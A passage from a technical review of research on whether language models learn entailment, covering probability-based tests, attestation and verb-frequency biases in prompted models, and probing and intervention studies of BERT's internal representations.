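Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also proved a more general result that doesn't depend on Grice's principles. If every difference in meaning changes the probability of some text, then there is a rule for reading entailment from the probabilities. The proof doesn't give the rule or establish whether a computer could apply it.

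### From an ideal model to a real one

An ideal model gives probabilities that nobody can measure by counting. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated how many sentences a researcher would have to collect to get the score right to within about 1. Four-word sentences would require about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly what GPT-3 was trained on. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷, or ten million times GPT-3's training text.

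A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, which might avoid this problem. But the score depends on p(y, y), the probability that someone writes the same sentence twice in a row. People repeat sentences so rarely that estimating this probability badly barely increases a model's training loss. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore doubted that their test would work with the neural models of the time. They tried it only on an artificial language with seven expressions and three possible situations, using simple models that predict each expression from the two before it. Entailed pairs scored closer to 0 than other pairs, as the theory predicts.

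Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues applied the test to real models and ordinary English. They used the training pairs of RTE, MNLI, the third round of ANLI, and WaNLI (about 103,000 pairs that crowd workers produced with the help of a language model). They merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label. The models came from six families, including GPT-2, OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, and ranged from 117 million to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models no labels, instructions or solved examples. For each pair, they computed the four probabilities and combined them.

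ROC-AUC measured how well the score separated the two labels. It is the chance, given here as a percentage, that a randomly chosen entailed pair ranks above a randomly chosen pair that is not entailed. A score that does no better than chance gets 50, and a perfect one gets 100. Because ROC-AUC depends only on ranking, it doesn't require a cutoff for how close to 0 a score must be to count as entailment.

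The test generally did better than chance and a length-based baseline on these datasets, but in the wrong direction. Entailed sentences scored higher than neutral ones, whereas the theory predicts the opposite. Contradictions, which should score low even under the theory, can't explain this, because the results were similar when Merrill, Wu and colleagues compared entailed pairs only with neutral ones. They also trained a small classifier to weight the four log probabilities, and the weights it learned broadly matched the reversed formula.

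Results on sentences generated from templates were more mixed:

| Construction | Premise | Follows | Does not follow | Direction that worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" and "or" | I saw James. | I saw James or Olivia. | I saw James and Olivia. | original |
| Numbers | At least two of the crops failed. | At least one of the crops failed. | At least three of the crops failed. | mostly original |
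| Quantifiers | All of the crops failed. | Some of the crops failed. | None of the crops failed. | reversed |
| Passives | Olivia saw Mia. | Mia was seen. | Olivia was seen. | reversed |
| Indirect objects | Liam baked Noah a cake. | Liam baked a cake. | Liam baked Noah. | reversed |

The quantifier row is not really evidence against the theory, because "None of the crops failed" contradicts the premise and should score lower than the entailed sentence in any case.

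A simpler explanation for the results on the large datasets is that the score measures how closely the two sentences are related. In MNLI, a hypothesis made entirely of the premise's words is usually entailed, and a model may well assign such a sentence a higher probability after the premise whether or not it follows. A length baseline doesn't rule this out. The passives are better evidence that the probabilities reflect more than shared words. "Mia was seen" and "Olivia was seen" differ only in which name they take from the premise, so the model must be sensitive to who saw whom to tell them apart. These sentences all come from a single template, so a comparison on MNLI pairs with equal word overlap would be more convincing.

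Merrill, Wu and colleagues found that better language models, meaning those that predicted a standard collection of web text more accurately, had higher ROC-AUC in separating the labels on the four large datasets. The link was weaker in some cases without the contradictions. Merrill, Wu and colleagues also tested saved copies of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia from different points in its training. Its ROC-AUC rose throughout, with a sharp increase on RTE, MNLI and WaNLI at around 1 billion tokens.

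### Why entailed sentences score higher

The theory assumes that writers avoid redundancy, so Merrill, Wu and colleagues checked how often this is true. They took runs of six sentences from books, news, reviews and other sources, and used two NLI classifiers, built on T5 and RoBERTa, to find cases where the first five sentences entailed the sixth. They kept only the cases both classifiers agreed on, then removed mistakes by hand.

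| Source | Sentences entailed by the five before them |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.24% |
| Books | 0.27% |
| Reuters news | 0.38% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.50% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 0.82% |
| Multi-News | 1.88% |

These figures are probably too low, since they omit any case that either classifier missed, but they are still far above what the theory predicts. Suppose a writer who could add an entailed sentence always has an alternative of the same length that conveys 10 nats of information. (A nat is a unit of information, and by a classic estimate a 30-character sentence carries at least 12.) The entailed sentence should then appear at most about 0.0045% of the time (e⁻¹⁰), which Merrill, Wu and colleagues round to 0.001%. Even against the 0.0045% limit, writers produced entailed sentences 50 to 400 times as often as predicted.

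About 44% of the entailed sentences repeated an earlier statement. One reviewer, for example, complained that a beer came with a lemon in it, then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. A Wikipedia passage, for example, argues that the extinct animal Glaucosaurus was neither a therapsid nor a carnivore, and concludes that it was very likely an edaphosaur.

The corpus study shows that the theory is wrong about redundancy, but this doesn't by itself explain the reversal, because at least 98% of the sentences in every source were still not entailed by what came before. Merrill, Wu and colleagues therefore tried changing the model of the writer in two ways.

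The first explanation is that writers repeat themselves in case the reader missed something. If so, putting several copies of x before y should remove the reversal, because the reader would almost certainly have taken in x by then. With five copies, entailed sentences still scored higher.

In the second, x can make y easier to take in, as an explanation does for its conclusion. If Δ(x, y) is the effort that x saves the reader of y, the score becomes

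E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y),

where E(x, y) is the score under the original theory. A neutral sentence has a higher E than an entailed one, but a premise usually does more to prepare the reader for a sentence that follows from it. If the difference in Δ is larger than the difference in E, the entailed sentence scores higher. This could also explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. "I saw James" does nothing to prepare a reader for "I saw James or Olivia", because Olivia has not come up before.

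As a check, they inserted irrelevant sentences, such as "James lives in Tokyo", between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France". The score fell as they added more, which this account predicts, but only models with around 70 billion parameters showed the effect consistently. The account was also devised after the results were known, and it doesn't yet predict which constructions will reverse. Alternatively, the models may be responsible rather than the writers. Language models tend to copy what is in their input, so they may overestimate p(y, y).

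Whichever explanation is right, the probabilities contain some information about entailment, which the models learned by predicting text. This weakens the claim that text holds too little signal for a model to learn any relation between the meanings of sentences. It doesn't affect Bender and Koller's main point, because the test doesn't connect sentences to the world.

The result also doesn't show that a model uses this information when asked whether one sentence follows from another. In the test, a researcher combines the four probabilities, and nobody has shown that a model does anything similar before it answers. The study found only that models that predict text better tend to separate the labels better. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in citing it for the claim that how well a model predicts text depends on its implicitly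 modelling entailment.

Results from prompted models suggest that a model's probabilities can begin to reflect entailment long before the model can answer questions about it. The 8-billion-parameter model that Madaan and colleagues trained from scratch still answered MNLI questions at chance after 2 trillion tokens, even with solved examples in the prompt. Pythia, which is only slightly larger, had shown its sharp rise on MNLI after about 1 billion tokens. Pythia's test was less demanding, because ranking entailed pairs slightly above the others is much easier than giving each pair the right label.

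## Experiments that swap premises, names and verbs in prompts to large models

A prompted model with attestation bias may answer that "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube" just because it would label the second statement true on its own. A hypothesis-only baseline doesn't measure this bias, because it tests what a classifier can learn from a dataset's hypotheses and their labels. A prompted model has been given few or no labelled pairs, but its training text includes a great deal about Google. To test for the bias, researchers keep the hypothesis and replace the premise, or keep the verbs and replace the names.

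In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of experiment on LLaMA-65B, PaLM-540B and GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). LLaMA and PaLM were base models, while GPT-3.5 had further training on instructions and human feedback.

### Entailments that hold in one direction

Their main test material was Levy/Holt, a dataset of short sentences in which a verb phrase links two names or nouns. The premise and hypothesis differ only in the verb phrase, as in "India exports tons of rice" and "India exports rice". Levy and Dagan collected the original 16,000 examples by turning the task into simple factual questions (*Annotating Relation Inference in Context via Question Answering*, 2016). A 2019 version by Xavier Holt includes the reverse of every entailment.

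McKenna and colleagues used only pairs in which entailment holds in one direction. For example, defeating a team entails playing it, but not the reverse. Half of the 1,784 pairs in the test set are entailments, and the other half are the same pairs reversed. A model that has learned only that "defeat" and "play" are related will give the same answer in both directions and get one of them wrong.

Fine-tuned models had done poorly at directional inference. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022) reports that RoBERTa learned to tell Levy/Holt's paraphrases from its unrelated pairs, but did no better than chance on the one-way pairs. Training on one-way pairs raised its score to 82.9, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. But a version given no premises scored 48.9, so much of that success may have come from artifacts. Prompting gives a model far less opportunity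 to learn such artifacts.

McKenna and colleagues wrote each pair as an "if ... then" sentence with three possible answers, and counted "neutral" and "contradiction" together as "not entailed". They put four solved examples in the prompt because LLaMA and PaLM performed close to chance without them. They also prompted each model to label the hypothesis alone as true, false or unknown, and classed it as attested if the label was "true". This shows which statements the model treats as true, but not whether it has memorized a particular sentence.

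### Random premises

In the first experiment, McKenna and colleagues replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one that suited the same kinds of names. For example, they replaced "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" with a premise that he resided in Texas, which does not entail the hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas. A manual check found that 9.6% of the new premises still entailed the hypothesis by accident.

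LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to answer "entailed" wrongly when the hypothesis was attested as when it was not, GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely, and PaLM 2.0 times. GPT-3.5 made this error on 41.3% of attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others. Accidental entailments could explain such a gap only if they were heavily concentrated among the attested hypotheses. Because the two base models, LLaMA and PaLM, behaved like GPT-3.5, McKenna and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from pretraining.

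With the original premises, GPT-3.5 answered "entailed" for 77.6% of the attested hypotheses, nearly twice as often as with random premises. The premise must therefore often have affected the answer, even when the model already labeled the hypothesis as true.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped. Its error rate fell slightly, to 39.0% when the hypothesis was attested and 17.6% when it was not, so the rate was still more than twice as high for attested hypotheses.

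### Changing the names

The second experiment kept the verb phrases and changed the names. One version used placeholders, such as "location X exports tons of food Y". The other two used real names of the same type, drawn from the rarest or the commonest 5% in a large collection of news. None of these changes affects the correct label, because entailment in Levy/Holt depends only on the verb phrases. The table shows recall, the percentage of entailments that each model found:

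| Names in the sentences | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Rare real names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Common real names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

McKenna and colleagues think models use names to look up memorized statements. On their account, a model trained on more text about a place, such as Helsinki, is worse at drawing new inferences about it.

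Recall alone exaggerates the loss of ability. GPT-3.5's precision, the share of its "entailed" answers that were right, rose from 62.4% with the original names to 68.8% with common ones. Since half the pairs are entailments, the precision and recall figures together imply that it answered "entailed" for about 74% of all pairs with the original names and about 40% with common ones. Its accuracy fell only from about 68% to 65%. The same calculation gives a drop in accuracy from 67% to 64% for LLaMA and from 74% to 65% for PaLM. Changing the names therefore made GPT-3.5 much less likely to answer "entailed", but only slightly worse at judging entailment. The drop in "entailed" answers is still evidence of memory, because the verb phrases had not changed.

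The effect was weaker on the first RTE challenge, whose sentences are longer and more varied. When common names were swapped in, GPT-3.5's recall fell from 96.5% to 80.5%, and PaLM's only from 84.0% to 82.0%.

### When truth and entailment disagree

McKenna and colleagues then divided the original pairs by whether attestation gives the right answer. It does when the premise is "Google bought YouTube" and the hypothesis is "Google owns YouTube". If the two are swapped, attestation gives the wrong answer, because "Google bought YouTube" is true but doesn't follow from "Google owns YouTube", since a company can come to own another without buying it.

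They measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which takes the model's confidence into account. If the model gives its chosen answer probability p, the pair's score is 0.5 + 0.5p when that answer is "entailed" and 0.5 − 0.5p otherwise. A researcher can set a cutoff and treat every pair that scores above it as an entailment. Each cutoff gives a precision value and a recall value, which together make one point on the curve.

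A random ranking has an AUC of about ξ, the share of pairs that are entailments. To make groups with different shares comparable, McKenna and colleagues used the normalised version from *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference*:

normalised AUC = (AUC − ξ) / (1 − ξ)

Chance is then 0 and a perfect ranking is 1, or 100%. If half the pairs are entailments, for example, an AUC of 0.75 becomes 50%. These are the results on Levy/Holt:

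| Model | Names | Attestation gives the right answer | Attestation gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | original | 65.5 | 8.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | placeholders | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | original | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | placeholders | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | original | 79.1 | 31.5 |
| PaLM-540B | placeholders | 58.1 | 46.6 |

With the original names, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 were close to chance on examples where attestation pointed to the wrong answer. GPT-3.5's gap shrank from 74 points to 47 when a majority vote of the three models decided which hypotheses were attested, so some of the 74-point gap may reflect how GPT-3.5 responds to particular wordings.

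This is strong evidence for attestation bias, but it doesn't show that the models relied on memory alone. A model that did would get every pair in the right-hand column wrong, and so score worse than chance there. The two groups are also nearly equal in size (947 and 837 pairs for GPT-3.5), so answering purely from attestation would be right only 53% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right about 68% of the time. Memory explains little of this advantage over guessing, though it strongly affected which pairs the model got right.

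McKenna and colleagues also ran a smaller test on GPT-4, without solved examples. Because they could not obtain its probabilities, they used F1 instead of AUC. GPT-4 scored 85.1 on questions where attestation gave the right answer and 67.6 on questions where it did not. Answering "entailed" every time would have scored 70.3 and 62.0 respectively, so GPT-4's advantage over that strategy shrank from 14.8 points to 5.6.

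### Common and rare verbs

Replacing names with placeholders hides facts a model might remember, but it leaves the verbs unchanged, so the model can still show relative frequency bias. For example, it may answer that "sprint" entails "run" only because "run" is more common.

To measure this bias, McKenna and colleagues used word counts from Google's collection of books in place of counts from the models' training text. They left out the third of the pairs in which the premise and hypothesis phrases were closest in frequency. With random premises and placeholder names, LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailed" when the hypothesis had the more common phrase. The effect was weaker with the original names, perhaps because the models could then rely on memory.

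Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found the same bias in newer models. They also fine-tuned the models on data from entailment graphs, which are networks recording which verb phrases entail which. A program builds these graphs from news articles without human labels. The table gives ordinary AUC on Levy/Holt, where chance is about 50:

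| Model | With the bias | Against it | Gap | With the bias, after fine-tuning | Against it, after fine-tuning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 12.3 | 85.2 | 62.5 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 8.5 | 80.8 | 62.2 | 18.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 58.8 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 84.25 | 70.55 | 13.7 | 85.25 | 69.67 | 15.6 |

On the normalised scale, the larger Llama's drop from 84.25 to 70.55 is roughly a drop from 69 to 41.

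In all four models, fine-tuning widened the gap between scores on pairs that agree with the frequency bias and scores on pairs that go against it. Cheng, Wang and Steedman conclude that fine-tuning made the models rely more on frequency and weakened their ability to reason from more common verbs to rarer ones. These results do not fully support the second claim. The gap widened mainly because scores rose on the pairs that agree with the bias, while scores on the other pairs rose or fell by less than three points. The results for Llama 3 8B after training on RTE or MNLI support the claim better, since its score on the pairs against the bias fell by three to four points.

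It is also hard to say how far relying on frequency is a mistake, because general words really are more common than specific ones. Cheng, Wang and Steedman found that in pairs of verbs from WordNet, such as "whisper" and "talk", the general verbs were on average about three times as frequent as the specific ones. In Levy/Holt, frequency gives the right answer for 972 (82%) of the 1,192 pairs that McKenna and colleagues could classify, so a model that understood every verb perfectly would agree with frequency just as often.

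The other 18% of pairs may also be harder. For example, "killed" entails "harmed", although "killed" is the more common word. Lower scores on such pairs could reflect their difficulty as well as a frequency bias. The random-premise experiment avoids most of this problem because almost none of its pairs are entailments, but a general hypothesis is more likely than a specific one to follow from a random premise by accident. Negated sentences would be a better test, because "not" reverses the direction of entailment without changing which verb is more common.

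### What remains without either cue

The models still did better than chance when neither bias could help them. With placeholder names, GPT-3.5 classed only two hypotheses as attested, while LLaMA classed 6.2% and PaLM 3.9%. Yet on the pairs where frequency gives the wrong answer, normalised AUC was 34.9 for LLaMA, 35.0 for GPT-3.5 and 47.3 for PaLM. McKenna and colleagues don't explain this result, but say it could come from undiscovered biases or from a general ability to draw inferences.

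The models can't have relied only on which verbs are related, because every pair also appears in reverse with the other label. They must have had some information about the direction of the inference that came from neither the names nor the frequency of the verbs. This supports the view that they partly compute how the two sentences are related, although an unknown cue in the verb phrases could have the same effect.

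### Attempts to remove the biases

Placeholders, the simplest remedy, narrowed the attestation gap for all three models on Levy/Holt in experiments by McKenna and colleagues, but they also lowered scores on the pairs where memory had helped. On the development pairs, PaLM's normalised AUC fell from 60.9 to 48.1 and GPT-3.5's from 49.2 to 39.8, while LLaMA's rose from 30.0 to 34.6. Placeholders also widened the frequency gap, probably because the models could then rely only on the verbs.

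Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, tried to use attestation bias to improve inference. Their method has the model rewrite the premise as several statements that the model takes to be true, asks it about the matching hypotheses, and combines the answers. To test whether buying a company entails owning it, the model might list several real purchases. If the entailment holds, the buyer should own the company in each case, so a model that answers from memory will tend to be right. To test whether owning a company entails buying it, the model might list real owners. Some of them will have founded their companies instead of buying them, which counts against entailment. The method improved the models' overall inference performance and substantially reduced the effect of attestation bias.

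A third approach trains the model on inferences about events that never happened. In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (2025), Cheng, Li and colleagues took verb pairs from entailment graphs and added random names. For example, "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" entails "Steve Jobs died in London". The model can't rely on memorized facts to judge such a pair, so it has to learn from the verbs. The researchers fine-tuned four models on 5,500 entailments and 5,500 non-entailments.

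They measured the bias with random premises, as the percentage of "entailed" answers for attested hypotheses minus the percentage for the rest. They also compared the fine-tuned models with the original ones prompted to reason step by step:

| Model | Bias, ordinary prompt | Bias, step-by-step prompt | Bias after fine-tuning | AUC with common names, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
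| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 | 61.0 → 68.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 | 60.0 → 72.3 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 | 59.1 → 71.0 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 69.6 → 76.7 |

A model that never answered "entailed" would have a bias of zero on this measure, so a lower figure is an improvement only if the model can still recognise entailments. The models recognised them better after fine-tuning (last column). Step-by-step prompting reduced the bias less than fine-tuning did, and it lowered the AUC of all four models on these pairs by two to four points.

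The training pairs had the same simple form as the test pairs, which probably helped. On ordinary SNLI pairs, which rarely contain names, no model's AUC changed by more than one point. Fine-tuning on entailment graphs also widened the frequency gap, so, like placeholders, it reduced one bias but strengthened the other. The gap may have widened because, in the graphs' entailed pairs, the hypothesis verbs are almost six times as frequent as the premise verbs.

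### Models of 2025 and 2026

There appear to be no published Levy/Holt results for the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether attestation bias and relative frequency bias have shrunk in them. The only reasoning model with published results on these tests seems to be DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a version of Llama trained on the written reasoning of a larger model. Its attestation bias was slightly higher than that of Llama 3 8B. But the ordinary prompt asked for an answer without any reasoning first, so the result is weak evidence of how such a model performs when it can reason at length.

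Tests on related tasks give mixed results. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 14 models 160 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One valid syllogism has the premises "All mammals walk" and "Whales are mammals" and the conclusion that whales walk. A model that answers from its knowledge of whales will wrongly reject this argument. They measured bias as accuracy when logic and plausibility agree, minus accuracy when they conflict.

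Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6 each had a gap of less than two points. All four were right at least 97.5% of the time even when the conclusion's plausibility suggested the wrong answer. Memory therefore misled them very little on these short arguments.

The largest gaps were 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, 31.6 for Llama 3.3 70B and 28.0 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next 80B. These figures probably overstate the bias, because Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions made of nonsense words as implausible, which left far more implausible conclusions than plausible ones. By their counts, a model that rejected every argument would show a gap of about 52 points without using any knowledge of the world. The Qwen model rejected most valid arguments and almost never accepted an invalid one, which alone would produce a gap of about 30 points.

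The content of an argument still seems to influence how small models judge its logic. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a high content effect on syllogisms for Qwen 3 4B, but warns that the data and metrics may not reliably distinguish this effect from noise.

*DERELAB* (2026) measured a different bias, in how models revise their beliefs. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 updated correctly far more often when new information agreed with its earlier belief than when it did not, a gap of 0.935 out of a possible 1. The gap was 0.670 for Qwen3-32B and 0.008 for the version that reasons at length before answering. Extended reasoning might also reduce attestation bias, but testing that would require random premises and changed names.

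## Probes and interventions inside the network

Most of the experiments so far evaluate a model by its answers or by the probabilities it assigns to words. Researchers also examine what happens between input and output. The smaller BERT, for example, has 12 layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token. If BERT uses the relation between "dog" and "animal" to determine entailment, some of these vectors should encode that relation, and changing them should change the answer.

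### What a probe measures

To train a probe, a researcher runs sentences through a model and saves the vectors, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Each vector gets a label, such as "noun" or "verb" for the word it belongs to. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the vectors and tests it on other sentences. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies a vector h by a table of weights A, adds constants b, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

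softmax(Ah + b)

A probe may achieve high accuracy because the vectors contain the property in an easily readable form, or because the probe learned the task itself from its labelled training examples. For example, if the vectors only identify which word they belong to, the probe can still memorize that "dog" is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. In a control task, every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always have tag 12 and "run" tag 31. A model can't have learned these tags in pretraining, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them word by word. The probe's selectivity is

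accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tried this with 45 part-of-speech tags on ELMo, a pretrained model slightly older than BERT:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word a vector belongs to.

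*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Random labels are easier to memorize when the vectors identify each word clearly. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that a property is missing. According to a survey of such methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it means that researchers cannot tell what the probe relied on.

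### What pretrained models encode about inference

Chen and Gao (2022), in *Probing Linguistic Information For Logical Inference In Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for the information that logic-based NLI programs need. They probed two sizes of BERT, two of RoBERTa, and DeBERTa before any NLI fine-tuning. As baselines, they probed random vectors and three older sets of word vectors, including GloVe. The table gives the best baseline score and the range over the five models. The last column shows the results after fine-tuning on MNLI, which they tested only for the three weakest properties.

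| What the probe had to find | Baseline | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How words in a sentence connect to or modify each other | 71.3 | 89–93 | 89–92 | – |
| The words that make two sentences contradict each other | 42.4 | 48–79 | 91–93 | – |
| Matching words, such as "saxophone" and "instrument" | 60.6 | 56–84 | 87–91 | – |
| The person a pronoun refers to | 51.3 | 49–52 | 62–89 | – |
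| Matching facts, such as being "a current NBA star" and playing in the NBA | 52.2 | 62–66 | 69–73 | 81–90 |
| Matching opinions, such as "It was terrible!" and "did not like the restaurant" | 51.3 | 43–56 | 63–67 | 76–80 |
| Whether a word is in an upward or downward monotone position, or neither | 51.9 | 38–55 | 50–66 | 58–69 |

The pretrained models encoded a good deal of information about grammar, word relations and contradiction, less about facts and opinions, and least about monotonicity. Fine-tuning on MNLI added 10 points or more on facts and opinions but usually only about three on monotonicity. This agrees with BERT's failure on MoNLI's negated sentences even after training on MNLI. Chen and Gao suggest that MNLI may have too few examples of monotonicity.

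However, the monotonicity score may be low partly because of errors in the probe's training labels, which a program assigned. The test sentences came from a different dataset, so any such errors would have lowered every model's score.

Chen and Gao also disagree with Hewitt and Liang's preference for linear probes. On matching words, BERT-base scored 57.4% with a linear probe and 89.0% with a probe that had a hidden layer. Chen and Gao take this gap as a sign that linear probes miss information about meaning. In support, the probe with a hidden layer did no better than guessing when the labels were random. This rules out memorizing, but the probe could still have learned part of the task from its 1,000 training examples, because real labels, unlike random ones, follow a pattern.

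### Information that a network doesn't use

A network can contain information that has no effect on its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tiny network that adds three numbers. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, its first internal unit holds 1 + 2 = 3, its second holds 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and its third holds 3. The output copies only the second unit. A probe could read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from the first unit, although changing that unit would never change the answer.

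*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on a task that required a property, such as verb tense, with models trained on a task that did not. When the models learned their word vectors from scratch, probes detected the property about equally well in both groups.

An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses the information. The researcher copies a vector from a run on one input into the same place in a run on another. If a network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third, copying the intermediate sum from a run on 4, 5 and 6 into a run on 1, 2 and 3 should change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. In the tiny network above, copying the first unit would leave the output at 6.

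### Copying word relations in BERT

Geiger and colleagues applied this test to the BERT model that had learned to handle MoNLI's negated sentences. They compared it with a simple algorithm that finds the relation between the two replaced words, reverses the relation if the sentences contain "not", and returns the result. In the table below, the first two rows are ordinary items, and the last two show what the algorithm predicts when the relation comes from the other item:

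| Premise and hypothesis | Word relation | "Not" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The children are not holding plants. / The children are not holding flowers. | general to specific | yes | entailment |
| Ana owns a pug. / Ana owns a dog. | specific to general | no | entailment |
| The children's pair, with the relation from Ana's | specific to general | yes | neutral |
| Ana's pair, with the relation from the children's | general to specific | no | neutral |

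Both original answers are "entailment". If the copied vector contained only the final answer, copying it would change nothing. If it contains the word relation, and BERT uses that relation as the algorithm does, both answers should become "neutral". When two items have the same word relation, copying should not change the answers.

Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places where BERT could store the word relation: each of its 12 layers at three positions, which were the premise's replaced word, the hypothesis's replaced word, and the special marker at the start of the input, from which BERT produces its answer. Linear probes recovered the relation at 34 of the 36 places, failing only at the marker in the first two layers. They also recovered the final answer almost everywhere, so they did little to narrow down where BERT stores the relation.

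MoNLI has 2,678 items, so copying between every pair of items takes about seven million runs for a single place. That was too many for Geiger and colleagues to do at all 36 places, so they tried a random sample of copies at each one and chose the most promising, the third layer at the hypothesis's replaced word. They then ran all seven million copies there.

They then searched for groups of items in which copying between any two members, in either direction, gave the answer the algorithm predicts. The largest group had 98 items, or 3.7% of MoNLI. Three more had 63, 47 and 37 items, and the four together make up about 9% of the dataset. If copying had changed the answers at random, finding even one group of more than 20 items would have been extremely unlikely.

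Random answers are an easy standard to beat, though. A copy with no effect also counts as a success whenever two items have the same word relation, which happens about half the time. Geiger and colleagues partly dealt with this by requiring copies that changed the answer, and each of the four groups contained many such copies.

They conclude that BERT "at least partially embeds a theory of lexical entailment and negation". "Partially" refers to how much of MoNLI their evidence covers. On the four groups, BERT's internal vectors have the effects that the algorithm predicts, but it is unknown whether this holds for the other 91% of the items. BERT may store the relation elsewhere for those items, or the search may have missed larger groups, since no known method can find the largest one fast enough. The largest group they found also contained closely related words, with only 13 of the 69 specific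 nouns in MoNLI, so BERT may follow the algorithm only for some kinds of words.

Later work also raised doubts about what the vectors contain. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that learns which part of a vector to copy. In a test of lexical entailment, it found a part that behaved exactly like a record of the relation between two words. But that part broke down into smaller ones that recorded which words were present. If an intervention copies the identities of "pug" and "dog", the network can compute their relation later and give the same answer as if the relation itself had been copied. An interchange intervention can therefore show that a vector affects the network's answer without showing what the vector represents.

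### Sentences with several quantifiers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues repeated the test on much harder sentences. Their dataset, MQNLI, combines "every", "some", "no" and "not every" with negation, adjectives and adverbs. In one pair, the premise "every baker eats no bread" contradicts the hypothesis "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm labels each pair by comparing matching phrases in the two sentences and combining the results step by step. For example, it determines how "bread" relates to "stale bread" before applying the quantifier.

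BERT scored 88.5% on test sentences that required it to combine familiar parts in new ways. An LSTM, an older kind of network that had no pretraining here, scored 46.3%. The difference can't all be due to pretraining, because the two networks also have different designs. BERT's score also depended on phrase labels in its training data, which marked the relations between matching phrases as well as between whole sentences. Without the phrase labels, BERT scored 54.5%.

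Geiger, Lu and colleagues ran their interventions on 1,000 sentence pairs that the network had labelled correctly. They tested each step of the algorithm separately by copying vectors between every two of these pairs. For almost every step, they found a substantial group of pairs on which BERT behaved as the algorithm predicts. The groups were much smaller for the LSTM. The relation between the two object phrases, for example, showed up most clearly in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the premise's adjective. Probes had detected this relation at nearly every location tested, but the interventions revealed only a few where it affected the answer.

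This is good evidence that BERT compares phrases in computing its answer, but weaker evidence that it follows the whole algorithm, because each step was tested separately on its own group of pairs. A group also needed only one copy that should change the answer, so in some groups most copies may have been expected to leave it unchanged. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) treats the result as partial and proposes training BERT to match the algorithm directly.

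### From birds to robins in later models

People who learn that birds have some property usually infer that robins have it too. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) studied this inference in four chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?", using an invented word so that the models could not answer from memory.

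A model could answer by category (a robin is a bird) or by similarity (robins are a lot like other birds). Both usually give the same answer, but they can differ because, by a measure based on human judgments, a bee is more similar to birds in general than a penguin is. On the question set built with this measure, the models got 79 to 85% right, but they were also more likely to say "yes" when the two things were similar.

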